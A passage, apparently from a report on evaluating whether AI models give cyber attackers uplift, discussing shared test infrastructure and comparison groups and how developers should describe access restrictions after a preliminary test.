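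Evaluators can also share costs. Several organisations could maintain shared simulated networks, test a comparison group that uses existing tools every few months, and compare each new model with the latest results. This would save almost half the cost of testing each additional model, although the comparison would be misleading if the defences or the criminal services had changed since the group was tested. Paskov and colleagues' experts also suggested using AI agents as trial participants to find faults in a study before any people take part.

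If a preliminary test shows that a model's samples pass behavioural checks unusually often, the developer can restrict access while evaluators investigate, without waiting for a full test. But a preliminary test cannot establish uplift, because it does not measure what the same attacker could have done with existing tools against a defender who responds. The developer should therefore describe the restriction as a precaution. Nor should it present a reassuring preliminary result as proof that the model gives attackers no advantage.
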